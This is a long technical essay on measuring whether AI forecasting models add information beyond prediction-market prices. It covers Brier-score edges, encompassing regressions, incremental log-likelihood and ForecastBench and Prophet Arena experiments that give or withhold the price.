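If forecasters answer different questions, the constant is no longer the same for all of them. Suppose the copier skips the strike, the question on which the market did worst. Its mean Brier score falls to 0.065, the best of the three, because its remaining questions are easier. Its edge corrects for this and stays at zero, behind the adjuster's.

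Statisticians often correct for this in another way, by estimating the difficulty of each question from the scores of everyone who answered it. The usual model is

Score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

The model fits a number for each question, called a question effect or fixed effect, that applies equally to every forecaster. Vaticinus shows that the edge and the Brier score again give the same ranking under this model. A forecaster's edge on question *i* is *A*ᵢ minus their Brier score. Since *A*ᵢ is the same for everyone who answered the question, the question effect absorbs it, and the forecaster effects only change sign.

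The next table gives the results when the copier skips the strike question. The adjusted columns show each forecaster's average over all three questions, using the model's estimate for the copier's missing score.

| | Brier score | Edge | Adjusted Brier score | Adjusted edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.065 | 0 | 0.071 | +0.092 |
| Adjuster | 0.138 | +0.025 | 0.138 | +0.025 |
| Outsider | 0.180 | −0.017 | 0.180 | −0.017 |

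The two adjusted columns again add up to 0.163 in every row and give the same order. But the copier now has an adjusted edge of +0.092, although it matched the price on every question it answered. The outsider did so well on the strike question that the model estimates it was fairly easy and fills in a score of 0.083 for the copier, whereas submitting the price would have scored 0.36. The estimate would usually be better with many forecasters, but it would still compare the copier with the other forecasters and not with the price. The adjustment removes the price from the ranking, so an adjusted edge of zero no longer means that a forecaster matched the price.

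Vaticinus attributes any remaining difference between the unadjusted edge and Brier rankings to the choice of questions, not to skill relative to the price. That is algebraically correct but understates how useful the unadjusted edge is. Subtracting the price's score itself corrects for difficulty, and ForecastBench uses a similar correction for market questions, as Bastani and colleagues explain.

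The correction is imperfect. Dominus found that when the price's Brier score on a question is one unit higher, the average forecaster's is only about two thirds of a unit higher. Edges therefore tend to be better on questions where the price scores badly, and a forecaster that answers mostly those will look better than it is. Forecasters that can choose their questions can also answer only where they expect the price to be wrong.

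### The check on ForecastBench data

Vaticinus tested the result on 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, with 370,972 resolved forecasts on market questions. The forecasts came from 342 configurations, each a model combined with a particular prompt and set of inputs. Within a round, every configuration answered the same questions. The rankings by edge and by Brier score were identical in all 25 rounds, and the sum of the two scores differed between configurations only by rounding error. Since the algebra guarantees this, the check confirms that the calculation was right and the panels were complete, but it is not independent evidence about the models.

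Edge and Brier score can rank forecasters differently when they answer different questions, as the human forecasts in the round of 21 July 2024 show. Vaticinus examined 23 superforecasters who had each answered at least 20 of the 56 market questions, and the correlation between their edge and Brier rankings was only 0.36. One had the 15th-best Brier score, 0.100, but the highest edge, +0.071. Another had the fourth-best Brier score, 0.050, but only the 20th-highest edge, +0.003. The price's Brier score was 0.171 on the first forecaster's questions and 0.053 on the second's. After Vaticinus added question effects, the edge and Brier rankings were identical again, and the two superforecasters moved to sixth and tenth place.

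In the same round, 130 AI configurations answered the full set of market questions. The market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than any of theirs. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked first among the configurations, with 0.100. ForecastBench had supplied the market price to 14 of the top 15, including GPT-4o. Ranking by edge did not change any of their positions.

Vaticinus describes such a ranking as rewarding whichever configuration copied best. Having the price clearly helped, but GPT-4o cannot have simply submitted it, because that would have scored much better. Its departures from the price worsened its score by about 0.03, so the top of this table includes forecasters that had the price and, on balance, did worse than the price itself.

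### What the zero adds

The best Brier score of the 130 was 0.100, but its edge was −0.03, so a forecaster that copied the price would have beaten it. The Brier score alone does not show this. The edge cannot change the order of the table, but it shows how each forecaster compares with the price, with zero meaning that the two did equally well. An evaluator can get the same information by entering the price as one more forecaster and seeing who finishes above it.

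An evaluator can also test whether a forecaster's average edge differs from zero. Following Wheatcroft, they can resample the questions many times and see how often the average stays above or below zero. Dominus did this for 527 ForecastBench entries in August 2026. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Adding the price to a ranking by Brier score would have shown which entries finished above it, but not which gaps were larger than chance could explain.

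An evaluator who compares forecasts with an outdated market price may mistake access to a newer price for skill. Suppose the evaluator records a price of 60%, news moves the market to 80%, and a copier then submits the new price. If 80% is the true probability, the copier has an expected edge of 0.2², or 0.04, without having done any forecasting. Foresight Arena reduces this problem by using the price at the deadline for submitting forecasts.

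A forecaster with a negative edge can still add information to the price. In the full three-question example, the outsider finished below the copier because it was too cautious about the rate cut and the merger, but it was the only one to correctly rate the strike unlikely. Averaging its forecasts with the prices gives 65%, 40% and 40%, for a Brier score of 0.148 against the price's 0.163. Doing the same with the adjuster's forecasts gives 0.150. Someone who already had the price would therefore have gained slightly more from the outsider, which ranked last, than from the adjuster, which ranked first. Three questions are far too few to establish this about a real forecaster, but the example shows why measuring added information requires a model of outcomes that includes both the price and the forecast, as the incremental log-likelihood does.

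## How to measure information added to the market price

Suppose half of a large set of questions will resolve to yes, and traders have a signal about each one that is right 80% of the time. The market price is then 80% when their signal points to yes and 20% when it points to no. A model that never sees the price has a different signal, which is right 70% of the time, so it forecasts 70% or 30%. The errors in the two signals are independent, so when the traders are wrong about a question, the model is no more likely than usual to be wrong about it.

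The price has an expected Brier score of 0.16 and the model has 0.21. A forecaster that copied the price would also get 0.16 and rank above the model. But a forecast made by multiplying the price's odds by the model's odds can score better than either one. A price of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and a forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. If both point to yes, the combined odds are 28 to 3, a probability of 90.3%. If the model points to no instead, the combined odds are 12 to 7, or 63.2%.

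Combining the price with the model's forecast gives an expected Brier score of 0.143 and an expected log score of 0.447 nats, against 0.500 for the price alone, a gain of about 0.053 nats per question. With that gain, a bettor who could trade at these prices without fees would typically grow their wealth by about 5.5% per question. Combining the price with the copier's forecast gains nothing, even though the copier ranks above the model.

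Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) argue in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that forecasters often disagree more because they have different information than because of random error. The traders and the model also have different information here.

### Regressing outcomes on the price and the forecast

Economists faced the same problem when they compared professional forecasts of national output. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, regressed the actual change in US output on the changes that two forecasters had predicted. They used changes instead of levels, so a forecaster could not get credit for repeating the last value. With a market price and a yes-or-no outcome, the encompassing regression becomes

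*y* = *a* + *b* × price + *c* × forecast + error

If the forecast contains information that the price lacks, *c* should differ from zero. Otherwise, *c* should be zero, and economists say that the price "encompasses" the forecast. If neither the price nor the forecast contains any information, *b* and *c* should both be zero, and the constant *a* gives the average outcome.

In the two-signal example, *a* is −0.285, *b* is 0.89 and *c* is 0.68. A price of 80% and a forecast of 70% give 90.3%, the same answer as multiplying the odds. The coefficients on the price and the forecast sum to 1.57. Fair and Shiller see no reason to force them to sum to one, since two worthless forecasts should both get a coefficient of zero.

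Fair and Shiller also require each forecast to use only information available when it was made. Otherwise, a model with as many adjustable parameters as data points could be fitted to the outcomes exactly and get a coefficient of 1, however bad it is at forecasting. A language model whose training data included the outcomes would get a high coefficient for a similar reason.

*Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) adapted the method to probabilities and compared three versions of the regression. The first leaves both coefficients free, the second makes them add up to one, and the third fixes the price's coefficient at one. In the two-signal example, the coefficient on the model's forecast is 0.68 in the first version, 0.25 in the second and 0.64 in the third.

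If the price is calibrated, all three coefficients are zero in the same cases, so the choice of version affects only the size of the measured contribution. If the price is miscalibrated, the two restricted versions can give a forecast a non-zero coefficient even when the forecast adds no information. Clements and Harvey found that the versions disagreed in this way for forecasts that made poor use of their own inputs. In their simulations, the free version was generally the most reliable, although all three could give too many false positives in small samples.

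*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, the Vaticinus preprint, uses log odds instead of probabilities:

log odds of yes = *a* + *b* × log odds of price + *c* × log odds of forecast

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so in the two-signal example *b* and *c* are both 1 and *a* is 0. The log-odds version also keeps every fitted probability between 0% and 100%, which the linear version does not.

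### Averages with weights that sum to one

A simpler approach is to take a weighted average of the price and the forecast, and find the weights that give the best score. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIA Forecaster* for an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 1,610 questions from liquid markets, the weights that minimised the Brier score were 67% on the price and 33% on the system. When each question was scored using weights fitted to the other questions, the average scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the price alone. The questions came from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they provide much less independent evidence than questions from 1,610 separate markets would.

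A weight of 33% is easy to interpret, but an average can understate what a forecaster contributes. In the two-signal example, the best average gives the model a weight of 25% and has a Brier score of 0.154, achieving just over a third of the possible improvement. When the price is 80% and the model's forecast is 70%, the true probability is 90%, higher than either, because the two reflect independent reasons to expect a yes. But every average of them lies between 70% and 80%.

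Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that any weighted average that gives weight to two or more different forecasts is suboptimal. They recommend "extremizing", which moves the average further from the long-run mean. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one. If the individual forecasters are overconfident, however, averaging may improve their calibration.

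Averaging log odds instead of probabilities has the same problem. In the two-signal example, the model gets a weight of 28% and the gain is only 0.016 of the available 0.053 nats.

*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) applies this kind of average, called a logarithmic pool, to football matches in Italy's Serie A. A statistical model picked the right result in 53.4% of 2,660 matches, and the bookmakers' closing odds did so in 54.8%. Although the model was nearly as accurate as the market, pooling the two, with a weight fitted on separate matches, gave the same log score as the market alone to four decimal places. The model's accuracy came from information that the odds already contained. The paper proposes that such comparisons report the fitted weight, rather than accuracy, as the main result.

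### Tests of equal accuracy

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate in 1995. For a forecaster and a market price, the calculation starts from the edge on each question:

*z* = mean edge ÷ standard error of the mean edge

If *z* is beyond about ±2, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The standard error has to account for related questions, whose forecast errors tend to be correlated. Diebold (2012) notes in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that you can use the test without knowing how the forecasts were made, so it works for surveys, prediction markets and expert judgement.

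In the two-signal example, the model's mean edge is −0.05, and 250 questions would give a *z* of about −2.6, correctly indicating that the model is less accurate than the price. In the log-odds regression on the same questions, the coefficient on the model's forecast would be about five standard errors above zero. This result is also correct, because a forecast can be less accurate than the price and still contain information that the price lacks.

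To measure a forecast's contribution with an accuracy test, an evaluator has to compare the price alone with a combination of the price and the forecast. Evaluators usually fit the combination on some questions and score it on others, which biases the comparison against the combination. If the forecast adds no information to the price, its true coefficient is zero, but the estimate will be slightly above or below zero by chance. This error moves the combination away from the price and makes its Brier score worse on average.

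Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this. "Nested" means that the larger model becomes the smaller one when some coefficients are zero, as the combination becomes the price-only model when *c* is zero. Write *m* for the smaller model's forecast, here the price, and *k* for the combination. Then

(*y* − *m*)² − (*y* − *k*)² = 2(*y* − *m*)(*k* − *m*) − (*k* − *m*)²

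If the combination's moves away from the price are pure noise, the first term on the right averages zero. The second term always lowers the result, so Clark and West add it back. Their adjusted statistic is the average of

(*y* − *m*)² − [(*y* − *k*)² − (*k* − *m*)²]

Suppose the price is 80%, which is also the true probability, and the combination moves to 83% for no good reason. This worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0009, the square of 0.03. The adjusted statistic is +0.012 if the event happens and −0.048 if it does not. With an 80% chance of the event, these average to zero. A positive average over many questions therefore indicates that the combination tended to move in the right direction. Clark and West note that their statistic is equivalent to a form of encompassing test.

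They recommend a one-sided test, with a threshold of 1.645 standard errors for a 5% significance level. In their 48 sets of simulations with a worthless extra predictor, a test meant to give false positives 10% of the time typically gave them less than 1% of the time without the correction and about 8% with it. The uncorrected test is therefore too strict and will often miss real contributions.

A fitted combination may not be ready to use even when the test result is significant. Its forecasts contain all the error from its noisy coefficients, including the part that the adjustment removes from the test. The information may be real, but the sample may be too small to estimate how much weight to give it.

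### When the forecast follows the price

Regression coefficients become hard to interpret when a forecaster has seen the price. Suppose the model in the two-signal example is shown the price, and its new forecast is a weighted average in log odds, with 90% weight on the price and 10% on its own original forecast. The best combination now multiplies the new forecast's log odds by 10 and subtracts 8 times the price's log odds, which recovers the original combination. The coefficient on the forecast has risen from 1 to 10 and the coefficient on the price has fallen from 1 to −8, although the model's private signal and the information available have not changed.

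Fair and Shiller give a similar example to explain why some economic forecasts had negative coefficients. An early forecaster predicts as well as possible from the data available. A later survey has the same data plus some news, but only a third of the respondents use the news. The regression gives the survey a coefficient of 3 and the early forecast −2, to make up for the respondents who ignored the news. The early forecast's coefficient is negative even though the forecaster made no mistake. Likewise, a negative coefficient on a market price does not mean that the price is negatively correlated with the outcome.

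Estimates also become unstable when the forecast and the price are highly correlated, or collinear. If a copier adds random noise of about 1.6 percentage points to prices of 80% and 20%, the true coefficient on its forecast is zero, but the standard error over 250 questions is about 1.6, so an estimate of +3 or −3 would not be surprising. If the copier adds no noise, no regression can separate the coefficients on the forecast and the price. Fair and Shiller encountered near-collinearity with two commercial forecasting firms, DRI and WEFA, whose predictions were so similar that neither had a significant coefficient when both were in the regression.

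Vaticinus compared ForecastBench configurations with and without the market price in the prompt. With the price, the coefficient on the forecast fell by 0.19 in the typical model family. The variance inflation factor, which measures how much collinearity increases a coefficient's variance, rose from 1.3 to 1.6. Vaticinus attributes the smaller coefficient to collinearity rather than a loss of information.

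This explanation seems incomplete. The change in the variance inflation factor raises the standard error by only about 11%, and simply mixing the price into the forecasts would have increased the coefficient. The main conclusion is still sound, because adding the forecast to the price improved the fit by about as much as before. The smaller coefficient is therefore not evidence that the models had lost information.

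### Incremental log-likelihood

The improvement in fit avoids most of these problems. To calculate it, an evaluator first fits the log-odds regression with the price alone, then fits it again with the forecast included. Each fitted model gives a probability to every outcome that occurred, and the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities is its log-likelihood, LL. The incremental log-likelihood is the difference per question:

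ΔLL = (1/*N*) × [LL(price and forecast) − LL(price only)]

If the model in the two-signal example mixes the price into its forecast, the regression can undo the mixing, so ΔLL stays at 0.053. The table shows the large-sample results for four forecasters. The last three have the same private signal but report it differently.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Coefficient on price | Coefficient on forecast | ΔLL (nats) |
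|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.160 | Not separable | Not separable | 0 |
| Reports its own signal (70% or 30%) | 0.210 | 1 | 1 | 0.053 |
| Combines its signal with the price | 0.143 | 0 | 1 | 0.053 |
| Exaggerates its own signal (99% or 1%) | 0.294 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.053 |

The exaggerating forecaster's ΔLL is as high as the others' because the regression scales its forecasts down. Anyone who took those forecasts at face value would do badly, since their Brier score is worse than that of a constant 50% forecast. Even a forecaster whose signal always pointed the wrong way would get the full ΔLL of 0.053, because the regression would give the signal a negative coefficient. Vaticinus therefore recommends publishing ΔLL alongside a measure of calibration or accuracy. Evaluators should also check the sign of the coefficient.

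Adding a predictor to a regression cannot worsen its fit to the data used to estimate it, so even a worthless forecast has a ΔLL of zero or more. In large samples, 2*N* × ΔLL for a worthless forecast follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1, so the expected ΔLL is 1/(2*N*). The last column of the next table shows the ΔLL that a worthless forecast exceeds 5% of the time if the questions are independent.

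| Questions | Average ΔLL of a worthless forecast | Exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 250 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

The bias matters most when evaluators compare groups that answered different numbers of questions. In ForecastBench, the number of resolved market questions per round fell from about 250 in 2024–25 to between 40 and 100 in 2026. Uncorrected figures would therefore have made newer models look more informative than older ones. Vaticinus corrects for the bias by subtracting 1/(2*N*) from every result. At 50 questions, the bias is about ten times the average contribution that Vaticinus reports for AI models after the correction.

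Subtracting the average bias does not remove the noise around it. One could instead fit the regressions on half the questions and measure the gain on the other half. That avoids the upward bias but introduces a downward one, for the reason Clark and West give. A worthless forecast would have an average gain of about −1/*N*, or −0.02 for 50 questions. Diebold argues that splitting a sample wastes data when the aim is to compare models, and that full-sample methods with a penalty for extra parameters are usually better. That advice seems sensible here, since there is only one extra coefficient to estimate.

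### Ranking individual forecasters

Vaticinus also checked whether these measures are stable enough to rank individual AI configurations. It split each round's questions at random into two halves, ranked the configurations on each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The averages over 25 rounds were:

| Measure | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.87 |
| Encompassing coefficient | 0.22 |
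| Incremental log-likelihood | 0.09 |

A configuration that ranks near the top by ΔLL on one half of the questions could rank almost anywhere on the other half. The usual formula for how reliability grows with test length implies that ΔLL would need roughly 70 times as many questions to be as reliable as the Brier score. On current question sets, a leaderboard of individual models ranked by ΔLL would mostly reflect chance.

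Low reliability can also mean that the configurations hardly differ in how much they add. If they all add almost nothing, there is no real order to recover. The same measure might rank forecasters well in a group where some add a lot and others nothing. The Brier score's high reliability shows only that its ranking is repeatable.

Vaticinus therefore uses ΔLL only for groups, averaging over many configurations. This reduces the noise from individual models, but less than it would if the forecasts were independent. The configurations in a round all answer the same questions, so an unexpected outcome affects many of them at once.

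As with the edge, forecasters should all answer the same questions, or ΔLL will partly reflect which ones they chose.

### Correcting a known price bias

Correcting a bias like the one Le found in political prices can also produce a positive ΔLL. Suppose half the questions are about politics and half about sport, and every price is 70% or 30%. The sports prices are right, but a political price of 70% corresponds to a true probability of 83%. A forecaster that corrects the political prices and copies the sports prices would have a ΔLL of about 0.012 nats, nearly a quarter of the gain in the two-signal example.

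If all the questions were about politics, the forecaster would get no credit for the same correction, because the price-only regression would already include it. That regression adjusts the price's log odds by a constant and a multiplier, so the forecaster gets credit only for correcting biases that this adjustment misses, such as those that vary by subject or time to resolution.

Such corrections can reasonably count as added information, although an evaluator could make them without the forecaster, using past prices and outcomes. Vaticinus tried to separate these corrections from the forecaster's other contributions by recalibrating the price before measuring ΔLL. The attempt was inconclusive because, with only one round of human forecasts, the recalibration was so noisy that it gave the AI models a spurious gain of 0.05 nats.

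### When copying is the right forecast

A user who wants the most accurate probability has good reason to want the forecaster to use the market price. A forecaster that ignores the market to stay independent leaves relevant evidence out of its estimate. In the two-signal example, the model's Brier score is 0.21 if it ignores the price, 0.16 if it copies the price, and 0.143 if it combines the price with its own signal. Lower scores are better, so even copying the price serves the user better than ignoring it.

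Submitting the price unchanged can also be the rational choice. The price may reflect the research of many people who lose money when they are wrong. A forecaster with no relevant information of its own has no reason to disagree with them, and one with weak information may not know how weak it is.

Suppose a forecaster sees a market price of 80% and has a private signal that is right only 55% of the time. Using the signal correctly improves its expected Brier score from 0.160, the score for copying the price, to 0.159. If the forecaster mistakenly believes the signal is right 70% of the time, its score worsens to 0.170. The possible loss from overconfidence is about ten times the possible gain, so copying the price is the better policy unless the forecaster has good evidence about its own reliability.

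Some evidence from AI systems supports using the price. Alur and colleagues found that their system was more accurate when it had access to market prices, and note that both humans and AI systems can benefit from them. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studied markets on whether particular words would be said, found that language models gave better-calibrated forecasts when they treated the market probability as a baseline to evaluate. Mixing these forecasts with the market probability improved the predictions further. The forecasters in both studies started from the price but did not simply repeat it.

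Vaticinus accepts the Brier score as the right measure for someone who wants the best probability to act on, and proposes ΔLL for someone who wants to know whether a forecaster would improve on a price they already have. Penalising forecasts for being close to the price would give forecasters a reason to move away from it even when they believed it was right. Neither the Brier score nor ΔLL creates that incentive. In the example, a forecaster that combines the price with its own signal gets the best Brier score and still gets the full ΔLL of 0.053 nats.

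## Experiments that give or withhold the crowd's forecast

Researchers can test whether a model copies market prices by running it twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without it, and changing nothing else. If the model puts the chance of a rate cut at 55% without the price and 76% with it, the price caused the 21-point difference, apart from any random variation between runs.

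### ForecastBench's paired runs in 2024

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) included this comparison in the first round of *ForecastBench*, with forecasts due on 21 July 2024. They tested 17 language models, all now long out of date. The 1,000 questions came partly from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and partly from datasets such as weather records and share prices.

ForecastBench's simplest prompt asked for a probability straight away. A longer "scratchpad" prompt asked the model to list reasons the answer might be no and reasons it might be yes, weigh them, state a first probability, and check whether it was too confident or not confident enough. A third version added summaries of news articles to the scratchpad. ForecastBench then ran each version again with the freeze value (the market price from about ten days earlier) and a short label such as "The community prediction."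 The instructions did not specify how much weight to give the freeze value.

The table shows Brier scores on the market questions for four models with the scratchpad prompt.

| Model | Neither price nor news | News only | Price only | Price and news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.078 | 0.101 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
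| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.106 | 0.111 |

When the four models had no news, seeing the price improved their scores by 0.022 to 0.045. The price also helped models that had no room to reason. With the simplest prompt, Claude 3 Opus improved from 0.136 to 0.093. Each model's score on the dataset questions was the same in both conditions, so the whole change in its overall score came from the market questions. That change moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 13th place to first.

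News made almost no difference to the scores of models that weren't given the price, and worsened the scores of models that were. The articles may have given those models reasons to move away from a price that already reflected the same news. This harm may not be general, because on 76 market questions that human forecasters also answered, GPT-4o given the price did slightly better with news (0.105) than without it (0.113).

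The price helped less on those 76 questions too, by 0.026 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.012 for GPT-4o. All 76 were about single events, whereas half of the full set asked about pairs of events, such as whether both would happen. Prices may have been especially useful for the pairs, though 76 questions are too few to be sure.

The scoring method probably exaggerated the benefit of seeing the price. When a market question had not yet resolved, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the latest crowd forecast instead of the outcome, which rewards agreement with the crowd even where the crowd is wrong. Suppose the true chance of an event is 80% but the crowd stays at 60%. Before the question resolves, a forecaster who copies the crowd has a squared error of zero, and one who correctly says 80% has an error of 0.04. Once it resolves, their expected Brier scores are 0.20 and 0.16, so the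 copier does worse.

### The same comparison on resolved questions

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* avoids this problem by returning to the July 2024 round and using only market questions that had resolved. It compares 46 matched pairs of runs from 17 base models. The runs in each pair used the same model and type of prompt, and differed only in whether the prompt included the price.

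When models were shown the price, their forecasts moved closer to it in all 17 model families, by a median of 7.7 percentage points. The Brier score also improved in every family, by a median of 0.033. If the price had no effect and the families were independent, all 17 would improve by chance about once in 130,000 tries. The families were not fully independent, since they all answered the same questions, but such a uniform result is still strong evidence of an effect.

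The incremental log-likelihood, which measures what a forecast adds to the price, was 0.0008 nats without the price in the prompt and 0.0028 with it. On the round's 256 questions, a forecast that added no information to the price would average about 0.002 nats by chance. The models therefore added almost nothing to the price in either condition, although their accuracy had clearly improved.

ForecastBench has continued to run its own models with and without the crowd's forecast, so Dominus could examine a much longer record, with 2,916 matched pairs over 30 runs. The questions within a pair are identical, so their difficulty cancels out. Showing the price improved scores in 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.66 points on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and a constant 50% forecast scores 50. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the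 displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.93.

Without the price, these models did little better than someone who answered 50% to every question. Seeing the price lowered their Brier score from about 0.24 to about 0.10, about 85% of the improvement they would have gained by copying it. The median improvement in the July 2024 pairs was much smaller, at 0.033. The reason for the difference is unclear, and the size of the effect in one round is evidently a poor guide to its size in another.

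These comparisons cover only the models that ForecastBench runs itself. Outside teams enter many of the systems near the top of the leaderboard, often with web search and other tools, and those systems have no matched runs. A system that can do its own research may depend less on being given the price, or it may depend on the price just as much and look it up.

### Why copying and sound updating can look the same

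In the paired runs, giving the model the market price changed its forecasts and made them more accurate. The model may have copied the price or sensibly updated its own view, and the runs can't distinguish between the two because both move its forecasts towards the market.

The earlier two-signal example shows how similar the results can be. The price is again 80% or 20%. An informed model has its own signal, which is right 70% of the time, while an uninformed model has none and forecasts 50% until it sees the price. The table gives each model's results without and with the price.

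| Model | Average distance from price | Brier score | Incremental log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, updates soundly | 25 → 13 points | 0.210 → 0.143 | 0.053 → 0.053 |
| Informed, copies | 25 → 0 points | 0.210 → 0.160 | 0.053 → 0 |
| Uninformed, updates soundly | 30 → 0 points | 0.250 → 0.160 | 0 → 0 |
| Uninformed, copies | 30 → 0 points | 0.250 → 0.160 | 0 → 0 |

All four models move closer to the price and improve their Brier scores, so neither result is evidence of copying. The incremental log-likelihood separates the two informed models, because only sound updating keeps the private signal. But the two uninformed models give identical results, because a forecaster with no private information should accept the price.

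The ForecastBench models resemble the uninformed ones. Their incremental log-likelihood was close to zero before they saw the price, so they had almost no information of their own to lose by copying it. Vaticinus makes the same point and concludes that the models added no independent information by converging on the price. That is right, but it doesn't show whether the models copied the price or updated on it. Testing that would require models with information the market lacks.

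The real models differ from all four in the table in one respect, though. They did not fully match the price, even though their departures from it added almost no information. On average, these departures made their forecasts worse, so the models would have scored better by copying the price more closely.

### Showing a model the human median

The ForecastBench runs compare two separate forecasts, made with and without the price. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) instead asked a model for a forecast, showed it the human crowd's forecast, and then let it revise its own. Their 31 yes-or-no questions came from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and had 925 human forecasters. The questions covered subjects such as the war in Gaza, the Booker Prize and air quality in Delhi.

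OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 answered each question three times. They gave a range, such as 40% to 55%, and the study used the midpoint as the forecast. A second prompt gave the models the human median and said it is "difficult for any single forecaster to out-predict crowd medians or averages." It also said that crowds are sometimes wrong, and asked the models to balance the risks of giving the crowd too much and too little weight.

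| Model | First forecast | After seeing the median | Average of first forecast and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models had better Brier scores after seeing the median, but averaging each first forecast with the median gave better scores than the models' own revisions. The differences were small but statistically significant, and they suggest that the models were not especially good at judging how much weight to give the crowd's forecast on a particular question.

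The squared error of the average of two forecasts equals the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. Averaging therefore always scores at least as well as the two forecasts do on average, and its advantage grows the more they disagree. A model that reviews the evidence and revises its forecast has no such guarantee.

A more demanding comparison would be with the median itself, but Schoenegger and colleagues do not report its score for this part of the study. It can be roughly estimated from the averaging formula. For GPT-4, the median's Brier score must have been about 0.09 plus half the mean squared gap between the model's first forecast and the median. A forecaster that copied the median would then have beaten GPT-4's revised forecasts unless the typical gap was more than about 30 percentage points. This threshold is approximate because the published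 scores are rounded.

The models made larger revisions when their first forecasts were further from the median, with correlations of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. This shows that they responded to the median, but not how much weight they gave it. A forecaster that always moves the whole way to the median would have a correlation of 1, and so would one that always moves a tenth of the way. The slope of revision size against distance from the median would distinguish them, since it would be 1 for the first forecaster and 0.1 for the second.

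The models also narrowed their ranges when the median fell inside them. GPT-4's average range shrank from 17.8 to 14.2 points and Claude 2's from 11.7 to 8.3. It is reasonable to become more confident when an independent source agrees. However, the models had read in the prompt that crowds are hard to beat, and Schoenegger and colleagues accept that the models may simply have done what seemed to be expected of them.

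The experiment also had no control group in which a model reconsidered its forecast without seeing the median. Some of the improvement could have come from making a second attempt, although that would not easily explain why the revisions tracked the gap so closely. The significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat three runs on each of 31 questions as 93 independent observations.

### Separating the price from the news

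In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on questions from Kalshi. Every model normally receives the same news sources and market data, including the last traded price and the current asking prices. For a sample of 100 events, the researchers also ran the models with only the market data, with only the news, and with neither.

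Models given both news and market data had the best average Brier score, and models given neither had the worst. Removing the news made the average only slightly worse, so market data alone provided most of the benefit. The news did make prediction quality less variable. It helped more in politics than in sport or entertainment, and it made some forecasts worse.

Adding news to the price helped a little on Prophet Arena, whereas it had hurt all four models in the 2024 ForecastBench table. The two benchmarks tested different models and used different search systems. Prophet Arena used GPT-4o with web access to find its sources, while ForecastBench used an older pipeline that wrote search queries and summarised the results. These differences, and the small sample of 100 events, make it hard to say whether newer models are better at using news that traders have already seen.

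All the models had both the market prices and the news for the full set of 1,367 events. GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market price 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. Of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, only GPT-5 scored better than the price, and its lead was well within the margin of error. The other four scored between 0.189 and 0.219, so a forecaster that copied the price would have ranked second, behind GPT-5.

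Yang and colleagues also plotted each model's forecasts against the prices it had seen. The forecasts generally followed the prices but were less extreme, especially when the market price was near 0% or 100%. Meta's Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100%, even when the market price was that high. Forecasts from GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 stayed closer to the price.

A model with independent evidence that agrees with the market should sometimes be more confident than the market, as in the two-signal example. The models' forecasts nearly always fell short of the price, which looks more like a compromise between the price and a vaguer view. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception and sometimes went slightly above prices of 50% to 60%. The plots include only markets that resolved to yes, so they do not show whether the models were equally cautious about events that the market considered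 very unlikely.

### Changing the number

Removing the price from the prompt takes away both a number and the information it carries. An altered-price experiment would instead change the number. For a question priced at 60%, the prompt might give 50% in some runs and 70% in others, each labelled as the market price. If the model's average forecasts were 52% and 68%, the 20-point change in the number would have moved the forecast by 16 points, a response of 0.8. A model that copies the number would have a response of 1, and a model that ignores it would have a response of 0.

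A brief literature search in late 2026 found no experiment that gave a model a false or shifted market price for a real forecasting question, though one may exist. The closest work is on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number the estimator has just seen, even an irrelevant one. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes earlier studies in which language models gave different estimates depending on whether they had seen a high or a low anchor.

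*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested several remedies for anchoring and found that asking models to reason helped most, but none eliminated it. In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026), pass rates on anchoring tests were only 8% to 18%, and models relied on arbitrary values even when the scenario made clear that those values were uninformative.

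These results make it plausible that a price draws a forecast toward it partly because it is a number in the prompt. But none of the studies tested forecasts of real events against a market, and a market price is usually worth following. The ForecastBench models also seem to have given the price too little weight, which is the opposite of what strong anchoring would suggest.

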